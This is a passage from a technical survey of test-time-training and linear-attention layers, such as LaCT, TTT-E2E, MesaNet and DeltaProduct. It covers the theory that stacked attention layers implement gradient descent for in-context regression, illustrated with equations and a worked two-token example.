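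Parallel gradients don't make the layer fast by themselves. Each gradient of a matrix state is a matrix too, so with B = 16 and vectors of 128 numbers, the layer would have to write 262,144 numbers to memory for every mini-batch. The dual form avoids this. For a plain linear f and a constant step size, let e_i = v_i − S_{t′}k_i be the error on pair i. Then

o_t = S_{t′} q_t + η Σ_{t′<i≤t} e_i (k_iᵀq_t),

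and the state at the end of the mini-batch is S_{t′} + η Σ e_i k_iᵀ. A few matrix multiplications give all the outputs and the final state, and the layer never builds the individual gradients. This is linear attention over the mini-batch with errors in place of values, much like the write-error form of DeltaNet. It is simpler, though, because no error depends on another error in the same mini-batch, and so there is no triangular system to solve. The dual form produces the same outputs and made training more than five times as fast on the hardware that Sun and colleagues used. They extended it to networks with nonlinear layers.

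### Chunks of thousands of tokens

Small mini-batches still leave most of a graphics processor idle. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training Done Right*, put typical use at under 5% of peak speed and attribute the low figure to memory traffic. The processor must load the whole state for each mini-batch, and with B tokens it can do at most about B operations per byte loaded. An H100 needs about 290 operations per byte to reach peak speed, so a mini-batch of 16 is far too small.

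Large Chunk Test-Time Training (LaCT) uses chunks of 2,048 tokens or more, and up to a million for sets of images. This raises utilization to as much as 70%. It also makes updates infrequent, so each one can use more compute. LaCT uses that compute to update a larger state, a network of three matrices with the gated form (SwiGLU) common in the feedforward layers of language models. The state can reach 40% of the model's parameters, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier designs. LaCT can also pass the gradient through Muon, an optimizer that makes the singular values of a gradient matrix roughly equal, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the step.

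LaCT's inner loss is −f(k_i; S)ᵀv_i, weighted by a step size for each token and summed over the chunk. This is the correlation loss of linear attention with a network in place of the matrix, and it still has no minimum. LaCT therefore rescales the weights to a fixed norm after every update so they cannot grow without limit.

A sum over a chunk ignores the order of its tokens, but in a language model no token may use information from later ones. LaCT therefore updates the state only after all the tokens in a chunk have read it. The state they read contains nothing from their own chunk, so ordinary attention over a sliding window has to supply that part of the context. The steps still run along the token axis, but there is one per chunk instead of one per token. On a text of 32,768 tokens with chunks of 2,048, the state changes only 16 times.

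In language models with 760 million and 3 billion parameters, LaCT predicted tokens late in the text better and retrieved facts more accurately than DeltaNet and gated linear attention. Zhang and colleagues gave the other layers the same sliding windows, so the comparison is fair for complete designs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chunk size because LaCT also has a larger state and a different optimizer.

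### Binding keys to values, or predicting the next token

In all these layers, the inner loss measures how well the state returns a value when given a key. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, call this key–value binding and replace it with the usual next-token prediction loss. Their network, TTT-E2E, is a transformer whose attention covers a sliding window of about 8,000 tokens. As it processes a text, it predicts each next token, and about every thousand tokens it takes one gradient step on the average prediction loss. Each step updates feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network. Individual layers have no separate losses, and the inner learning needs no keys or values.

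The model predicts each token using weights that have not yet been updated on that token, so the inner loss is also the loss used to evaluate the model. "End-to-end" refers both to this and to the outer training, which optimizes the starting weights for prediction after the inner steps. In a toy model without attention, inner steps helped only slightly when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but brought the model almost level with full attention when the starting weights had been optimized this way.

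Tandon and colleagues converted a key–value-binding model into TTT-E2E one change at a time to measure how much the change of loss contributes. The models had 760 million parameters, and the texts were about 8,000 tokens long. The figures are average prediction losses, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window attention, no inner learning | 2.827 |
| Key–value binding | 2.818 |
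| Binding, with the output read at the key from the old state | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss instead of the binding loss | 2.806 |
| Fewer but larger updated layers (TTT-E2E) | 2.805 |

Tandon and colleagues regard a difference of 0.001 as insignificant, so only the change of loss had a clear effect, raising the gain over the model without inner learning from 0.008 to 0.021. Enlarging the mini-batch from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens significantly hurt both kinds of model, which suggests that LaCT gains speed by giving up some accuracy per update.

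With 3 billion parameters, TTT-E2E kept an advantage over full attention on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, while Gated DeltaNet and Mamba 2 did worse relative to full attention as texts grew longer. TTT-E2E was much worse than full attention at exact recall. It found a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

TTT-E2E takes gradient steps across tokens, but each gradient passes back through several layers before it reaches the weights. Tandon and colleagues point out that the whole network then amounts to a single recurrent layer. In a binding model, one can study a layer's state against that layer's own loss, but TTT-E2E has no separate loss for each layer, so an update in one layer can be understood only through its effect on the final prediction.

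*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, keeping the write inside one layer but using a linear projection of the network's hidden state at the next position as the target. The layer therefore learns to predict what follows. The method works on pretrained models. On LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long documents, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.6 points and Mistral-7B's by 3.7.

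### An exact fit to all past pairs

A larger network does not cure the other weakness of the delta rule, which is that fitting the newest pair can spoil the fit to older ones. For a linear model there is a direct cure, because least squares has a closed-form solution. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, built a layer around it, the mesa layer. Its state at token t is the matrix that minimizes

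½ Σ_{i≤t} ‖S k_i − v_i‖² + (λ/2)‖S‖².

The second term is a regularizer of trained strength λ. It keeps the entries moderate and makes the solution unique even when the keys do not cover every direction. Let G_t = Σ_{i≤t} v_i k_iᵀ and H_t = Σ_{i≤t} k_i k_iᵀ. Setting the gradient to zero gives S(H_t + λI) = G_t, and so

S_t = G_t (H_t + λI)⁻¹.

G_t is the state of linear attention, and H_t records how the keys overlap. If λ is very large, H_t hardly matters and S_t approaches G_t/λ, which is the linear attention state scaled by a constant.

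In the two-token example, G_2 = (1, 0), and H_2 has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Without regularization the solution is (1, −0.75), which recovers both stored values exactly. The order of the pairs doesn't matter, because G_2 and H_2 are sums. With λ = 0.25 the state is about (0.74, −0.40), and the readings are 0.74 and 0.12 instead of the stored 1 and 0. A mesa layer with a regularizer is therefore optimal for its own objective but does not reproduce the stored values exactly.

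Inverting a d × d matrix from scratch takes on the order of d³ operations, too many to repeat at every token. The Sherman–Morrison formula updates the old inverse instead. Each new key adds one outer product to H_t, and the formula gives the resulting change in the inverse, which is also a single outer product. With P_t = (H_t + λI)⁻¹ and P_0 = I/λ,

P_t = P_{t−1} − (P_{t−1}k_t)(P_{t−1}k_t)ᵀ / (1 + k_tᵀP_{t−1}k_t).

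This takes on the order of d² operations. Substituting it into S_t = G_t P_t gives an update that looks familiar:

S_t = S_{t−1} + (v_t − S_{t−1}k_t) k̃_tᵀ,  k̃_t = P_{t−1}k_t / (1 + k_tᵀP_{t−1}k_t).

Tumma and colleagues use this identity to prove their equivalence between linear attention and DeltaNet. The layer computes the same error as the delta rule but writes the correction along k̃_t instead of k_t. In the example with λ close to zero, k̃_2 is close to (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to the first key. The error is −0.6, so the layer adds (0, −0.75) and reaches (1, −0.75). This leaves the first reading unchanged, whereas the delta rule lowered it to 0.64.

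So one step per token is enough for an exact fit, because P_{t−1} records which directions the earlier keys occupy.

This recursion is hard to train at scale because each P_t depends on the previous one in a way that rules out parallel computation along the text. Adding a forget gate also makes the inverse unstable, because the gate discounts the regularizer along with the old pairs, and the regularizer then decays exponentially. When von Oswald's group returned to the original layer at 400 million parameters, training was about ten times slower than with their newer version. Perplexity was also about 23% worse, which they attributed to the missing forget gates.

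### Iterations inside one layer, at one token

The newer version comes from von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*. It never computes the inverse, or even S_t. It carries two matrices from token to token,

G_t = α_t G_{t−1} + β_t v_t k_tᵀ,  H_t = α_t H_{t−1} + β_t k_t k_tᵀ,

with a forget gate α_t and a write rate β_t. The regularizer stays outside the recurrence, so forgetting cannot weaken it. For each query the layer solves

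(H_t + λI) x = q_t

and outputs G_t x. (MesaNet has a separate λ for each key coordinate; one is enough here.)

The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which minimizes ½xᵀ(H_t + λI)x − xᵀq_t over x. Each iteration moves to the lowest point along a search direction, then chooses the next direction so that moving along it does not undo earlier progress. With exact arithmetic, the method needs at most d iterations in d dimensions. Most of the computation in each iteration is a multiplication by H_t. Because H_t is a sum of outer products, this multiplication has the form of linear attention, so MesaNet can use existing parallel code for it.

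Take the example again, with λ = 0 and the second key as the query. If x starts at q_t, the layer's first answer is 0.6, the same as linear attention. After one iteration the answer is 0.16, and after two it is 0, the correct value. (MesaNet itself starts from a rescaled query, which saves some work.)

These iterations all take place within a single layer at a single token, so they are steps along neither the token axis nor the depth axis. G_t and H_t stay fixed throughout, x is not carried over to the next token, and the residual stream changes only when the layer adds its finished output. The iterations improve a rewritten query. They don't descend the key-to-value loss step by step, since the values do not appear in the function that the solver minimizes. The number of iterations depends on the solver's stopping rule and on how difficult the system is to solve, and it is not evidence that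 the state improves across tokens or that the representation improves across layers.

*Gated KalmaNet* (Peng, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) solves the same regression with another iterative method. Peng and colleagues argue that MesaNet is numerically fragile. A linear system is harder to solve accurately when its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, is larger. The 16-bit format common in training has a relative precision of about 0.007, so a condition number of 500, which occurs in MesaNet, allows a worst-case relative error of 3.5. In various settings, Peng and colleagues could not train MesaNet from its public code without numerical failures.

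Peng and colleagues' layer makes λ proportional to the size of H_t, which caps the condition number and keeps the computation stable. It then applies Chebyshev iteration, a form of gradient descent with momentum whose coefficients follow from bounds on the eigenvalues. But because λ grows with H_t, the regularization does not weaken as pairs accumulate, as it would with a constant λ, so the layer stays some distance from the unregularized fit however long the text becomes. They have released models with 8 and 32 billion parameters that combine this layer with attention.

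### Between one step and an exact solution

Other designs use less computation than MesaNet and more than DeltaNet. The most direct way to do this is to take several gradient steps at each token. Repeating the step on the same key-value pair achieves little, since for a key of length one, two steps with a write rate of 0.5 equal one step with a rate of 0.75. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore computes several keys, values and write rates from each token and takes one step for each set.

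In practice, their layer treats each token as several consecutive tokens and keeps only the last output. Its steps therefore still run across tokens, with several steps for each original token. These steps don't systematically bring the state closer to an exact fit, because each one can still disturb the fit to older pairs.

Extra steps per token can help a layer track permutations of objects. A write rate of 2 makes a step reflect the state, and products of reflections can represent permutations. With write rates up to 2, one layer that takes n steps per token can in principle track a sequence of permutations that each move at most n + 1 objects. In experiments with three objects, a single layer with two steps per token learned the task, while DeltaNet needed three layers. On this task, extra steps per token could replace extra layers, even though steps within a layer and steps across layers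 change different things.

Preconditioned delta rules keep a single step and improve its direction, as the exact recursion does, but they replace P_{t−1} with a substitute that takes less compute. Tumma and colleagues keep only the diagonal of H_t, which holds a running total of the squares of each key coordinate. Coordinates with larger totals receive smaller writes. For stability, the layer limits the scaling factors to a range around 1, such as 2/3 to 3/2. With factors at the two ends of that range and β = 1, the example ends at (0.76, −0.72). The loss over both pairs is 0.036, compared with 0.065 for the delta rule and 0 for the exact fit.

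At 1 billion parameters, this correction raised average accuracy on retrieval tasks from 33.9% to 35.0% for Gated DeltaNet and from 34.6% to 34.9% for KDA. It slowed training by roughly 10%, but the corrected Gated DeltaNet still trained more than 20% faster than MesaNet. A diagonal is a better substitute when the main directions of H_t lie close to the coordinate axes, which depends on the keys. Tumma and colleagues found that they lay fairly close in a trained DeltaNet.

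*OSDN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also scales the write key coordinate by coordinate, but its layer learns the factors as it reads the sequence. A second gradient descent adjusts them so that a write removes more of the error on its own pair. This descent uses only the keys and write rates, so the layer can compute all the factors before it updates the state. At 340 million parameters, recall improved by 32% over DeltaNet. At 1.3 billion, the fraction of the error left after a write fell from 0.432 to 0.265, but perplexity and general benchmark scores stayed level with DeltaNet's. This fraction is a weak guide to the quality of the whole memory, because the ordinary delta rule with a write rate of 1 and keys of length one would reduce it to zero and could still damage older pairs.

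### How much an exact solution gains

The comparison in *MesaNet* is the best test of solver quality because it changes little else. Von Oswald and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 50 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a public text dataset. They used the same architecture around the sequence layer, trained every model on the same data in the same order, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. MesaNet used 30 conjugate-gradient iterations. The perplexities below are for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, and recall is average accuracy on six tasks that require finding information in the text.

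| Layer | Perplexity, SlimPajama | Perplexity, average of six datasets | In-context recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 11.01 | 14.05 | 40.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.89 | 13.87 | 39.5 |
| MesaNet | 10.83 | 13.79 | 41.8 |
| Attention over the last 1,024 tokens | 11.00 | 13.97 | 40.8 |

MesaNet is best in every column, but by small margins. Replacing one gradient step with a nearly exact solution lowers average perplexity by 0.08 relative to Gated DeltaNet and raises recall by 2.3 points. A transformer with full attention reaches 52.3% on recall, over ten points more than MesaNet. The two have about the same average perplexity, but MesaNet predicts better than the transformer over roughly the first 500 tokens and worse after that.

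The state's limited size probably explains more of the remaining gap in recall than the solver does. A text of 2,048 tokens contains far more pairs than a matrix of this size can keep distinct, so even the exact solution is only the best compromise among them.

When von Oswald and colleagues let MesaNet's solver stop as soon as its error fell below a set tolerance, it averaged about 9 iterations and the model performed as well as with all 30. Using the same reduced number of iterations for every token and head worked less well, and did the most harm late in the text, where the systems for some heads have become harder to solve. The layer's arithmetic is roughly that of gated linear attention multiplied by the number of iterations, so even 9 iterations require much more computation. But when generating text one token at a time, where moving data takes longer than computing, MesaNet was about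 as fast as the other linear attention layers.

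## One gradient step per layer: reading depth as iteration

If a linear attention layer takes one full-batch gradient step, the next layer could take a second, provided each token's residual stream carried the error left by the first. A stack of ten such layers would run ten iterations of gradient descent.

This idea comes from research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its slow weights stay fixed. The prompt contains inputs with their labels and ends with a query, an input without a label. Researchers often study in-context learning using linear regression, where a linear function generates the labels and the best possible answer is known.

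### A slot that holds an error

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that one linear attention layer can take one gradient step on such a task. Each token joins an input x_j to its label y_j, so x_j is now only part of the token's representation. Call the place of the label the label slot. If labels are single numbers, the model to fit is a row vector w, with the loss

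L(w) = ½ Σ_{i≤n} (w x_i − y_i)².

A gradient step changes w by some Δw. The new error on pair i is

(w + Δw) x_i − y_i = w x_i − (y_i − Δw x_i),

so subtracting Δw x_i from the label changes the loss in the same way as adding Δw to the weights. A layer can therefore take the step by changing labels, without storing w.

The slow weights that do this are simple. The key and query matrices both select x_j, the value matrix selects the label slot, and the layer multiplies its output by −η, where η is the step size. Let every token attend to all n examples, including later ones (full attention). After the residual connection adds the output, the slot holds

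y_j − η Σ_i y_i (x_iᵀx_j) = y_j − Δw x_j,

and Δw = η Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ is the gradient step from w = 0.

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning*, found these moving labels unnatural, since machine learning normally fixes the labels and updates the model, and thought the extension to several layers unclear. Their own proof keeps the labels fixed. Let δ_j^(ℓ) be the content of the slot after layer ℓ, with δ_j^(0) = y_j, and let w^(ℓ) be the weights after ℓ gradient steps from zero. Every layer uses the same matrices, so

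δ_j^(ℓ) = δ_j^(ℓ−1) − η Σ_i δ_i^(ℓ−1) (x_iᵀx_j).

The claim is that δ_j^(ℓ) = y_j − w^(ℓ)x_j. It holds at the start, because w^(0) = 0. If it holds after layer ℓ − 1, the next layer subtracts

η Σ_i (y_i − w^(ℓ−1)x_i)(x_iᵀx_j) = (w^(ℓ) − w^(ℓ−1)) x_j,

which turns the slot into y_j − w^(ℓ)x_j. So the claim holds after every layer.

Linear attention adds values to its state without subtracting what the state already predicts. Here the values are prediction errors, so the same additive update takes gradient steps on the squared error.

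The query's slot starts at 0 and goes through the same updates, which leave −w^(ℓ)x_query in it. Reversing the sign gives the prediction. Ding and colleagues add the condition that the query must not attend to itself. Attending to itself would do no harm in the first layer, because its slot is still 0. From the second layer on, the slot would count as the error on a pair with label 0, and the network would start to fit that pair as well.

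The residual stream holds one error per token, and no part of this network stores the weight vector w^(ℓ). A linear attention layer would build the matrix Σ_i δ_i^(ℓ−1)x_iᵀ as its state. This matrix is proportional to that layer's change in w, but no component adds up these changes across layers. Someone who knows the original labels could work out w^(ℓ) from the errors if the inputs span the whole space. A delta-rule layer, by contrast, stores the fitted model as its state.

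### The two-token example over depth

We reuse the earlier pairs as examples, with inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and labels 1 and 0. We set η to 1 and add the query (0, 1).

| After layer | Slot, first token | Slot, second token | Slot, query | Implied weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.48 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.065 |
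| 3 | 0 | −0.216 | 0.48 | (1, −0.48) | 0.023 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | (1, −0.75) | 0 |

Only the slot columns exist in the network. The first layer fits the first pair and creates an error of −0.6 on the second. The second layer corrects that error but disturbs the fit to the first pair, and the third layer refits the first pair. The delta rule stopped at (0.64, −0.48) because the text had no more tokens, whereas the process over depth continues until the last layer.

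Ding and colleagues prove that it converges to a least-squares solution w*. With H = Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ,

w^(ℓ) − w* = (w^(ℓ−1) − w*)(I − ηH).

In the example, H has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, so each layer multiplies the remaining distance by −0.6 along the first eigenvector and by 0.6 along the second. This step size makes the larger of the two factors, in absolute value, as small as possible. If the eigenvalues were further apart, any step small enough to avoid diverging along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue would make slow progress along the one with the smallest, and the network would need more layers.

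### What one trained layer does

The construction proves only that suitable slow weights exist. To test whether training produces them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, each with ten examples in ten dimensions and a new linear function. They compared it with one gradient step whose step size they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The losses were the same, and the predictions and their sensitivity to the query agreed closely.

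They also compared the slow weights, since two different algorithms can give similar answers. Only certain products of the matrices affect the output, and these products can be rescaled against each other without changing it. After correcting for this, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss as either. On inputs from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse together. When applied repeatedly, both diverged at full strength but steadily lowered the loss over 50 applications once their updates were scaled by 0.75.

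Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) prove in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that if the inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, the single layer with the lowest training loss takes exactly one gradient step. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer takes a preconditioned step. Even when a random neural network generates the labels, the best layer takes a step on a linear regression. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that this is probably because the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure in the labels.

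A single linear attention layer cannot invert a matrix, as the exact solution requires, and one gradient step is the best it can do. The one-layer match therefore establishes what the trained layer computes, but it is weak evidence about whether training would produce gradient descent in a network that could implement other algorithms.

Real prompts also present inputs and labels as separate tokens. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two-layer models on this format, the loss matched the loss after one gradient step, not two. During training, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token, which they take as a sign that the layer copies each label into the token of its input. They could train this model only with softmax attention in the first layer. The number of layers is therefore an upper limit on the number of steps, since some layers may do other work.

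### Deeper models and GD++

With several layers, the trained models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues explained the difference with a variant they call GD++, in which each layer also changes the inputs:

x_j ← x_j − γ Σ_i x_i (x_iᵀx_j) = (I − γH) x_j.

The sum is again linear attention, with the input as the value, so one head can update the label slot and the input together.

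The label slot still holds an error y_j − w x_j on the original input, because the new input is a fixed matrix times the old one. But the next gradient step uses a different H. In terms of the original inputs, it is a step of preconditioned gradient descent. An eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)², which for a suitable γ shrinks the large eigenvalues more than the small ones. In the example, γ = 0.25 turns 1.6 and 0.4 into 0.576 and 0.324, reducing their ratio from 4 to about 1.8. With its step size raised to about 2.2, the second layer multiplies the remaining distance to (1, −0.75) by 0.28 instead of 0.6.

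A model that applied one trained layer twice performed as well as GD++, and averaging its weights with the GD++ construction did not hurt performance. A model with five different layers also agreed almost perfectly with GD++, once each layer had its own η and γ. In the five-layer model, though, the simple correction was no longer enough, and averaging the weights raised the loss. So the evidence for deeper models is mostly about their behavior rather than their weights. Von Oswald and colleagues also introduced GD++ because plain gradient descent did not describe these models, and they tuned its parameters, so a close fit is less surprising than the one-layer match.

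Some theory supports reading depth as iteration. According to Mahankali and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues found that k steps of a generalized GD++ correspond to a critical point of the training loss for k linear layers. The gradient vanishes at a critical point, but the loss may be lower elsewhere.

Feedforward layers extend the idea to nonlinear functions. If a feedforward layer first replaces x_j with features m(x_j), the next attention layer can take a gradient step on a linear model of those features. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with both kinds of layer on sine-wave regression and found that it closely resembled a feedforward network whose output layer had taken one gradient step.

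### Preconditioning first, then one step

All these models were trained directly on regression. In the paper that introduced the mesa layer, von Oswald and colleagues asked whether training on next-token prediction would produce the same mechanism. They simulated sequences in which each observation s_{t+1} is a matrix times s_t plus noise, where the matrix is fixed within each sequence but differs between sequences. To predict well, a model has to estimate the matrix from the sequence itself, which means regressing each observation on the previous one.

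When each token already contained the current and the previous observation, a single linear attention layer again learned one gradient step, almost exactly. For deeper models the researchers proposed a different algorithm. (Stacking the plain steps gives a biased method when attention is causal.) Write G_t = Σ_{i<t} s_{i+1}s_iᵀ and H_t = Σ_{i<t} s_i s_iᵀ. The regularized least-squares prediction is

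G_t (H_t + λI)⁻¹ s_t,

the same formula as in the mesa layer. The stack approximates (H_t + λI)⁻¹s_t by starting from x = s_t and repeating

x ← x + α (s_t − (H_t + λI) x),

once per layer. As in MesaNet, linear attention can compute the product H_t x. A momentum term can speed up the iteration. The last layer multiplies the result by G_t, and this counts as one gradient step on preconditioned inputs.

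The layers before the last one never use the errors on the labels. They improve a rewritten input, much as the solver inside a MesaNet layer does, and the loss on the labels falls only at the end. Yet this difference can be invisible from outside. With full attention, λ = 0 and α = 1, the output after ℓ layers is

G Σ_{k<ℓ} (I − H)^k s,

which is exactly the prediction of ℓ plain gradient steps of size 1. In the two-token example, both methods give 0.6, 0 and 0.216 at the second input for one, two and three layers. Comparing outputs cannot separate them, so one has to look at what the layers hold in between.

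Von Oswald and colleagues used linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to read a chosen quantity from a layer's representations. They fitted one kind of probe to the next observation, which should become easier to read if the layers approach the target step by step, and another to the preconditioned input. In a six-layer linear attention model, both kinds of probe improved with depth and sequence length. The researchers conclude that the model descends the loss over layers while also improving its conditioning.

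The second probe gives stronger evidence. Almost any network that builds up its prediction gradually would pass the first, but there is little reason to expect a network to represent the vector (H_t + λI)⁻¹s_t unless it is solving something like this regression. Even if the probe recovers this vector, later layers may not use it.

The model's error at each sequence length also closely followed six steps of the preconditioning algorithm, whose settings the researchers had tuned for performance, not for resemblance to the model. The trained matrices were so regular that the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each head with 16 and average the compressed weights with the trained ones almost without loss. The compressed weights gave a third description of the model, which was the most exact, but the researchers found its formula hard to interpret as optimization or to connect exactly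 to their algorithm.

The results largely carried over to complete transformers with softmax attention, feedforward layers and ordinary tokens. Both probes improved with depth, and models with three and seven layers had almost the same error curves as three and seven steps of the preconditioning algorithm. The first layer in these models joined consecutive observations, so the matching numbers do not mean that each layer performed one step. When the observations had enough dimensions, the researchers could swap any one softmax layer except the first for a linear one with little loss in performance.

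The joining of consecutive tokens also explains why the trained models failed at first on ordinary regression examples given in the order input, label, input, label. They wrongly treated each label as a predictor of the next input, which is unrelated to it. Their error rose briefly before it fell, as it also does in language models.

### Softmax layers and long prompts

Von Oswald and Niklasson's group found that a single softmax head could not match a gradient step, even on simple regression. For small scores, the softmax weight of example i is roughly proportional to 1 + x_iᵀq. The x_iᵀq term gives the gradient step, but the 1 adds the average label. Two heads did much better, and their trained weights showed that one head subtracted most of this offset from the other's output.

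The offset can disappear by itself in long prompts. In *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout*, Xu and Fang (2026) prove that for inputs from a broad family of bell-shaped distributions, the output of a softmax head approaches a fixed linear function of the current token as the prompt grows. The input covariance determines this function up to a positive factor. If the queries and keys select the input and the values select the label, one head takes a step in the direction of the gradient. If the labels average zero, their contribution to the offset vanishes.

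Xu and Fang then stack K softmax layers with the same label slot as before and show that the stack approximates K gradient steps. They assume, as an idealization, that the long-prompt approximation holds equally well at every position. Under causal attention, an early token attends to only a few examples, and their error bound for position j shrinks only like 1/√j.

In a test of an eight-layer stack whose weights were constructed rather than learned, the predictions approached those of eight gradient steps as prompts grew. The nominal step size was only 0.01, so unless the inputs have a very large variance, all eight steps point in almost the same direction, and the test hardly shows whether later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, as they do in the two-token example.

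### Other routes to the same answer

Small trained networks can also solve regression without iterating. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied lines with a slope and an intercept. The least-squares slope is C/V, where C is the covariance of inputs and labels and V is the variance of the inputs. Linear attention only multiplies and adds, so it has to approximate the division through many steps of gradient descent. But layer normalization divides a vector by its standard deviation. In Hagiwara's two-layer construction, the second layer writes V and −V into two coordinates that dominate this standard deviation, so normalization divides the other coordinates by V.

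Hagiwara trained ten such models with the least-squares answer as the target. In two of them, the division in the second layer had a correlation above 0.9 with 1/V. The model with the lowest error had a correlation of only 0.51, so it presumably used another method. Hagiwara notes that two layers may be too few for gradient descent to be competitive, so the result is limited evidence about deep networks.

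A related experiment shows that inferring the number of steps from the size of the error can be misleading. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) compares a trained two-layer model with gradient descent and finds that the model's error is about the same as after four steps with a step size of 0.5. The known construction needs three layers to implement two steps, so a two-layer model seems too small to take four.

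### Refinement over depth in language models

Tests on language models are less direct, because nobody knows in advance which regression, if any, the model should be solving. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) tested sensitivity to example order. LLaMa-7B's predictions depended much more on the order of eight examples from a news classification dataset when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was trained on them with any of three gradient methods. The full-attention construction uses only sums over examples, so their order does not affect it. LLaMa-7B therefore does not run that algorithm. But its attention is causal, which makes order matter even in a stack built to take gradient steps, so the result does not rule out every form of descent over layers.

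Other studies find gradual improvement over depth without identifying a loss. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, decoded predictions from intermediate layers of several open models. Early layers mostly ranked common tokens highest, and later layers replaced these guesses with tokens that suited the context. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) ran a block of layers repeatedly with the models' weights fixed, blending the results to keep the computation stable. Accuracy rose modestly but consistently on several benchmarks. Von Oswald and colleagues similarly needed damping when they repeated a single trained layer. Their layer lowered a known regression loss at each repetition, whereas in the inner-loop experiment only the final answers improved.

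*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) suggests another way depth could help. The first and last layers turn the representation by nearly 90 degrees, while most middle layers turn it by similarly small angles. The study compares this pattern to ensemble averaging, in which the errors of many similar estimates partly cancel. It also finds that language model loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Averaging independent errors would reduce a squared error at that rate, whereas gradient descent on a well-conditioned regression reduces it by a constant factor per layer (0.36 in the two-token example). The comparison is only suggestive, because the measured loss is the outer loss on next tokens, and descent on a badly conditioned regression can also be slow.

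## When attention is causal: how steps over layers and steps over tokens meet

A stack of layers that takes gradient steps on a regression needs full attention, so that every example has access to the errors of all the others. Most language models use causal attention, which hides later positions. Ding and colleagues analyzed the same slow weights under a causal mask. As the number of layers grows, the stack approaches the state that a delta-rule layer reaches by processing the tokens one at a time, instead of the least-squares solution it approaches with full attention.

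### A separate model at every position

The label slot of token j again starts with y_j and contains an error δ_j^(ℓ) after layer ℓ. Under a causal mask, the sum stops at the position itself:

δ_j^(ℓ) = δ_j^(ℓ−1) − η Σ_{i≤j} δ_i^(ℓ−1) (x_iᵀx_j).

With full attention, one weight vector w^(ℓ) accounts for all the slots. Now each position needs its own, because each has seen different data. Ding and colleagues define these vectors by w_j^(0) = 0 and

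w_j^(ℓ) = w_j^(ℓ−1) + η Σ_{i≤j} (y_i − w_i^(ℓ−1)x_i) x_iᵀ,

and prove by the same induction as before that δ_j^(ℓ) = y_j − w_j^(ℓ)x_j.

This is not quite a full-batch gradient step for position j, because the weights inside the bracket have index i. A true gradient step would compute every error with w_j, the model being updated, whereas the causal stack computes the error on pair i with w_i, which is fitted only to the first i pairs. If a later pair worsens the fit to pair i, the slot at position i does not change, because that position cannot attend to later ones.

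### The two-token example under a causal mask

The inputs are again (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with labels 1 and 0, a step size of 1 and the query (0, 1).

| After layer | Slot, first token | Slot, second token | Slot, query | Weights at second token | Weights with full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | (0.64, −0.48) | (0.64, −0.48) |
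| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | (0.64, −0.48) | (1, −0.48) |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | (0.64, −0.48) | (1, −0.75) |

After two layers, full and causal attention give the same weights at the query, (0.64, −0.48). These weights predict 0.64 for the first input, which leaves an error of 0.36 on that pair. With full attention, the first token's slot contains this error, and the third layer corrects it. Under the causal mask, the slot contains 0, because the weights at the first position are still (1, 0), which fit the first pair exactly. All the errors that the layers can read are zero, so further layers change nothing, and the prediction for the query stays at −0.48 instead of continuing to −0.75.

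The delta rule with β = 1 ended at the same point, (0.64, −0.48), after one pass over the two tokens. If the pairs come in the opposite order, both procedures end at (1, 0).

### The limit over layers is the delta rule

Each layer adds ηδ_i^(ℓ−1)x_iᵀ to the weights at position i, and it adds exactly the same term at every later position. The weights therefore have the form

w_j^(ℓ) = Σ_{i≤j} a_i^(ℓ) x_iᵀ,

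where the coefficient a_i is the same for all positions that can see pair i. It equals η times the sum of the slot's contents at position i over the layers so far. In the example, the second token's slot goes through 0, −0.6 and 0, so a_2 = −0.6.

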